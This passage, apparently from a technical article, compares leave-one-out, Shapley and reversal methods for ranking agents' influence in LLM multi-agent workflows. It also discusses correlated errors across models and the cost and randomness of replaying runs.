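An agent's rank also depends on which result is measured. Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind one agent at a time in MDTeamGPT, a workflow that imitates a medical consultation. They measured the accuracy of the workflow's diagnoses and scored its answers to questions about medical ethics. Ranking the agents by their effect on each score gave nearly opposite orders. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08.

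The diagnostic test had only 100 questions, so a difference of 0.01 is a single question, and part of the reversal may be chance. The ranking was still useful. Replacing the models of three agents chosen using the ranking raised the ethics score by four percentage points with no loss of accuracy, whereas removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

### Which teammates are present

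The weights in the formula determine which combinations of agents count. Leave-one-out uses only the full team, while the Shapley value uses every combination. Lu and colleagues also tried two variants of the Shapley value, the Owen value and the Myerson value. The Owen value lets agents join in predefined groups, and the Myerson value takes account of which agents can communicate with each other.

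Leave-one-out usually gave a similar ranking to the Shapley value. Their correlation, averaged over the tasks and arrangements, was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the intervention. The Shapley value took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens to compute. Agreement was highest when one agent was essential, such as the coder or an orchestrator. When the researchers recalculated the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, the correlation for the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average.

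They then checked whether the differences mattered in practice by intervening on the top-ranked agent, then the top two, and so on, and scoring each ranking by its average success over all these stages. On average, leave-one-out scored only 0.004 lower than the Shapley value, and a typical score was 0.38. The largest gap was 0.040. This test makes rankings look more alike than they are, because the average includes the stages where no agents or all agents receive the intervention, and success at those stages is the same for every ranking. The choice of intervention and arrangement mattered much more than the choice between these rankings, with scores ranging from 0.26 to 0.49 within one kind of task.

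The leave-one-out and Shapley rankings agreed much less in the office workflow, where two agents both looked up customers and sent email. The second added nothing when the first was present. The correlation between the two rankings for removal was 0.50 when these agents worked alone and 0.10 when they worked as equals. Most agents had leave-one-out scores near zero, while the Shapley value gave them credit for what they did in smaller teams. The same overdetermination gives every member of a unanimous committee a leave-one-out score of 0.

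### Models that make the same mistakes

Agents with different roles can also be redundant if they run the same model, because they are then likely to make the same mistakes. Using different models reduces this problem less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will agree often simply by being right:

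| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. But on the HuggingFace questions, sharing a base architecture was associated with 7.6 percentage points more agreement, and coming from the same company with 6.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these shared origins.

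Two studies from 2026 found large correlations in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between models. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research. Some questions surprise everyone, which pushes all the errors in the same direction, so a fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions.

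*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If 15 models each answered correctly 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

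A workflow of agents with different names and roles may therefore contain fewer independent opinions than it seems to. Shared instructions have a similar effect, since a mistake in them can mislead every agent that receives them. The grader can also share the agents' errors. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key inflates the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company. If an operator grades a workflow this way, replacing an agent with a model from another company could lower the workflow's score without making its answers worse.

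### Two checkers that run one model

This example shows how shared errors affect a ranking. Three agents check drafts before publication, and the workflow blocks any draft that at least one of them flags. X and Y run the same model with the same instructions, so they always agree, and they flag 40% of drafts. Z runs a different model and flags 10% of drafts, independently of X and Y.

In the logs, the workflow blocks every draft that X flags and 10% of those that X passes, so X's correlational score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Y's score is also 0.9, and Z's is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. But removing X or Y alone changes nothing, because they flag the same drafts. Removing Z lets through the drafts that only Z flags, which are 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of the total.

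A rewriting test gives a third answer. Turning X's flag into a pass has no effect, because Y still flags the draft. Turning X's pass into a flag blocks the draft unless Z had already flagged it, which changes the result for 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of drafts. The table also gives Shapley values for the share of drafts that the workflow blocks:

| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
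| Removing the agent | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Reversing the agent's output | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The zeros are the right scores for an operator who wants to save money by removing one checker, but they don't justify removing both X and Y, because that would let through 36% of all drafts. The reversal score is relevant to security, since an attacker who controlled X could block every draft that would otherwise pass but could not get a flagged draft published. The correlational score is useful for predicting which drafts the workflow will block.

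To measure the effect of an error in the model that X and Y share, the operator has to change the model in both at once, as with the committee members that ran the same program.

### The cost and randomness of replays

Counterfactual rankings need many runs. If a workflow makes J calls to agents, CAIR needs about J(J + 1)/2 calls to analyse one query, because it reruns the rest of the workflow after each change. The longest analysis by Giloni and colleagues covered 13 calls and took 24 minutes. They estimate that 15 queries with 70 calls each would take about a week. CAIR runs these analyses in advance. When a new query arrives, it finds the most similar query it has already analysed and reuses that ranking. This takes almost no time but assumes that the agents' influence is similar for both queries.

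Leave-one-out compares the full team with the team missing each agent in turn, so a team of six requires seven versions of the workflow. The Shapley value requires 2⁶ = 64, one for every subset of the team, including the empty one. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, measuring the effect of removing agents across all four arrangements of the office workflow cost $44 with leave-one-out and $145 with the Shapley value. For research questions, it cost $1,857 and $4,165. Shapley values based on a language model's predictions cost between $15 and $27 for any of the four kinds of task, but some of those predictions failed, so the saving can be worthless.

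Each version may also need several runs, because the same input does not always produce the same output. Shah explains that the output of commercial services can vary even at a "temperature" of 0, the setting at which a model always chooses its most likely next token. The order of rounding in the arithmetic can change with the number of requests a server is handling. A model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed starting point for its random numbers, reproduced its output exactly.

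Lu and colleagues used a temperature of 0, but when they repeated their removal experiments in the Minecraft tasks, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.76 to 0.86 for different teams. We would therefore expect some disagreement between two methods, since two runs of the same method also disagree. Small scores are especially doubtful, and the median size of a Shapley score for replacing a model was 0.012, or about one task in a hundred.

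Chen and colleagues give a formula for the noise in C3. With n alternatives and B replays in total at one point in the workflow, the variance of a message's estimated credit is

σ²n² / (B(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message. With four alternatives, 16 replays and a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation can be as high as 0.29. Four times as many replays would halve it. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, but a fixed budget has to cover more messages in a longer workflow. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) names this growth in cost as C3's main limitation.

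Even with a large budget, an operator cannot always replay a run accurately. Liu and Li note that a text record cannot restore hidden information, undo an irreversible action or return an outside service to its earlier state. If an agent has already sent an email or deleted a file, the operator needs a saved copy of the whole environment to find out what would have happened otherwise.
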